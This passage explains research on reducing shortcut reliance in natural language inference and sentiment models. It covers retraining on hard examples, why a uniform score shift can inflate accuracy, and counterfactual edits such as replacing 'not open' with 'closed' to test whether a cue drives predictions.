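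Another method in the study gave a better balance. It fine-tuned the model a second time, on about 66,000 training pairs that a simple model had failed to learn or had learned and then forgotten. Accuracy rose to 55.9% on the non-entailed half and stayed at 91.8% on the entailed half. Most of the gain remained when the researchers removed the counterexamples to the overlap rule (all 782 non-entailed pairs with full overlap) from the second round. The model still scored 50.3% on the non-entailed half.

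Even a model's overall score can improve without the model learning anything new. If the baseline already gives entailed pairs higher entailment scores than non-entailed ones, lowering all the scores by the same amount can raise accuracy. It would be more informative to measure how often a random entailed pair gets a higher entailment score than a random non-entailed pair. Shifting all the scores equally doesn't change this rate, so an increase would show that the model had become better at telling the two groups apart.

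Editing the shortcut out of a pair, as Ravuru and Srivastava did, is a more direct test of reliance. For example, an edit could change "The door is not open" to "The door is closed". If the model's predicted probability of contradiction falls, the model was responding to the word "not" as well as to the meaning. After successful debiasing, the average change should be close to zero. This test also works for necessary features, because the edit preserves the meaning that the feature helps express.

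Ravuru and Srivastava's results on sentiment classification suggest that researchers should test whether a cue affects a model's predictions before debiasing against it. They found cues that correlated with the labels, but none passed this test, and debiasing against them did not help.
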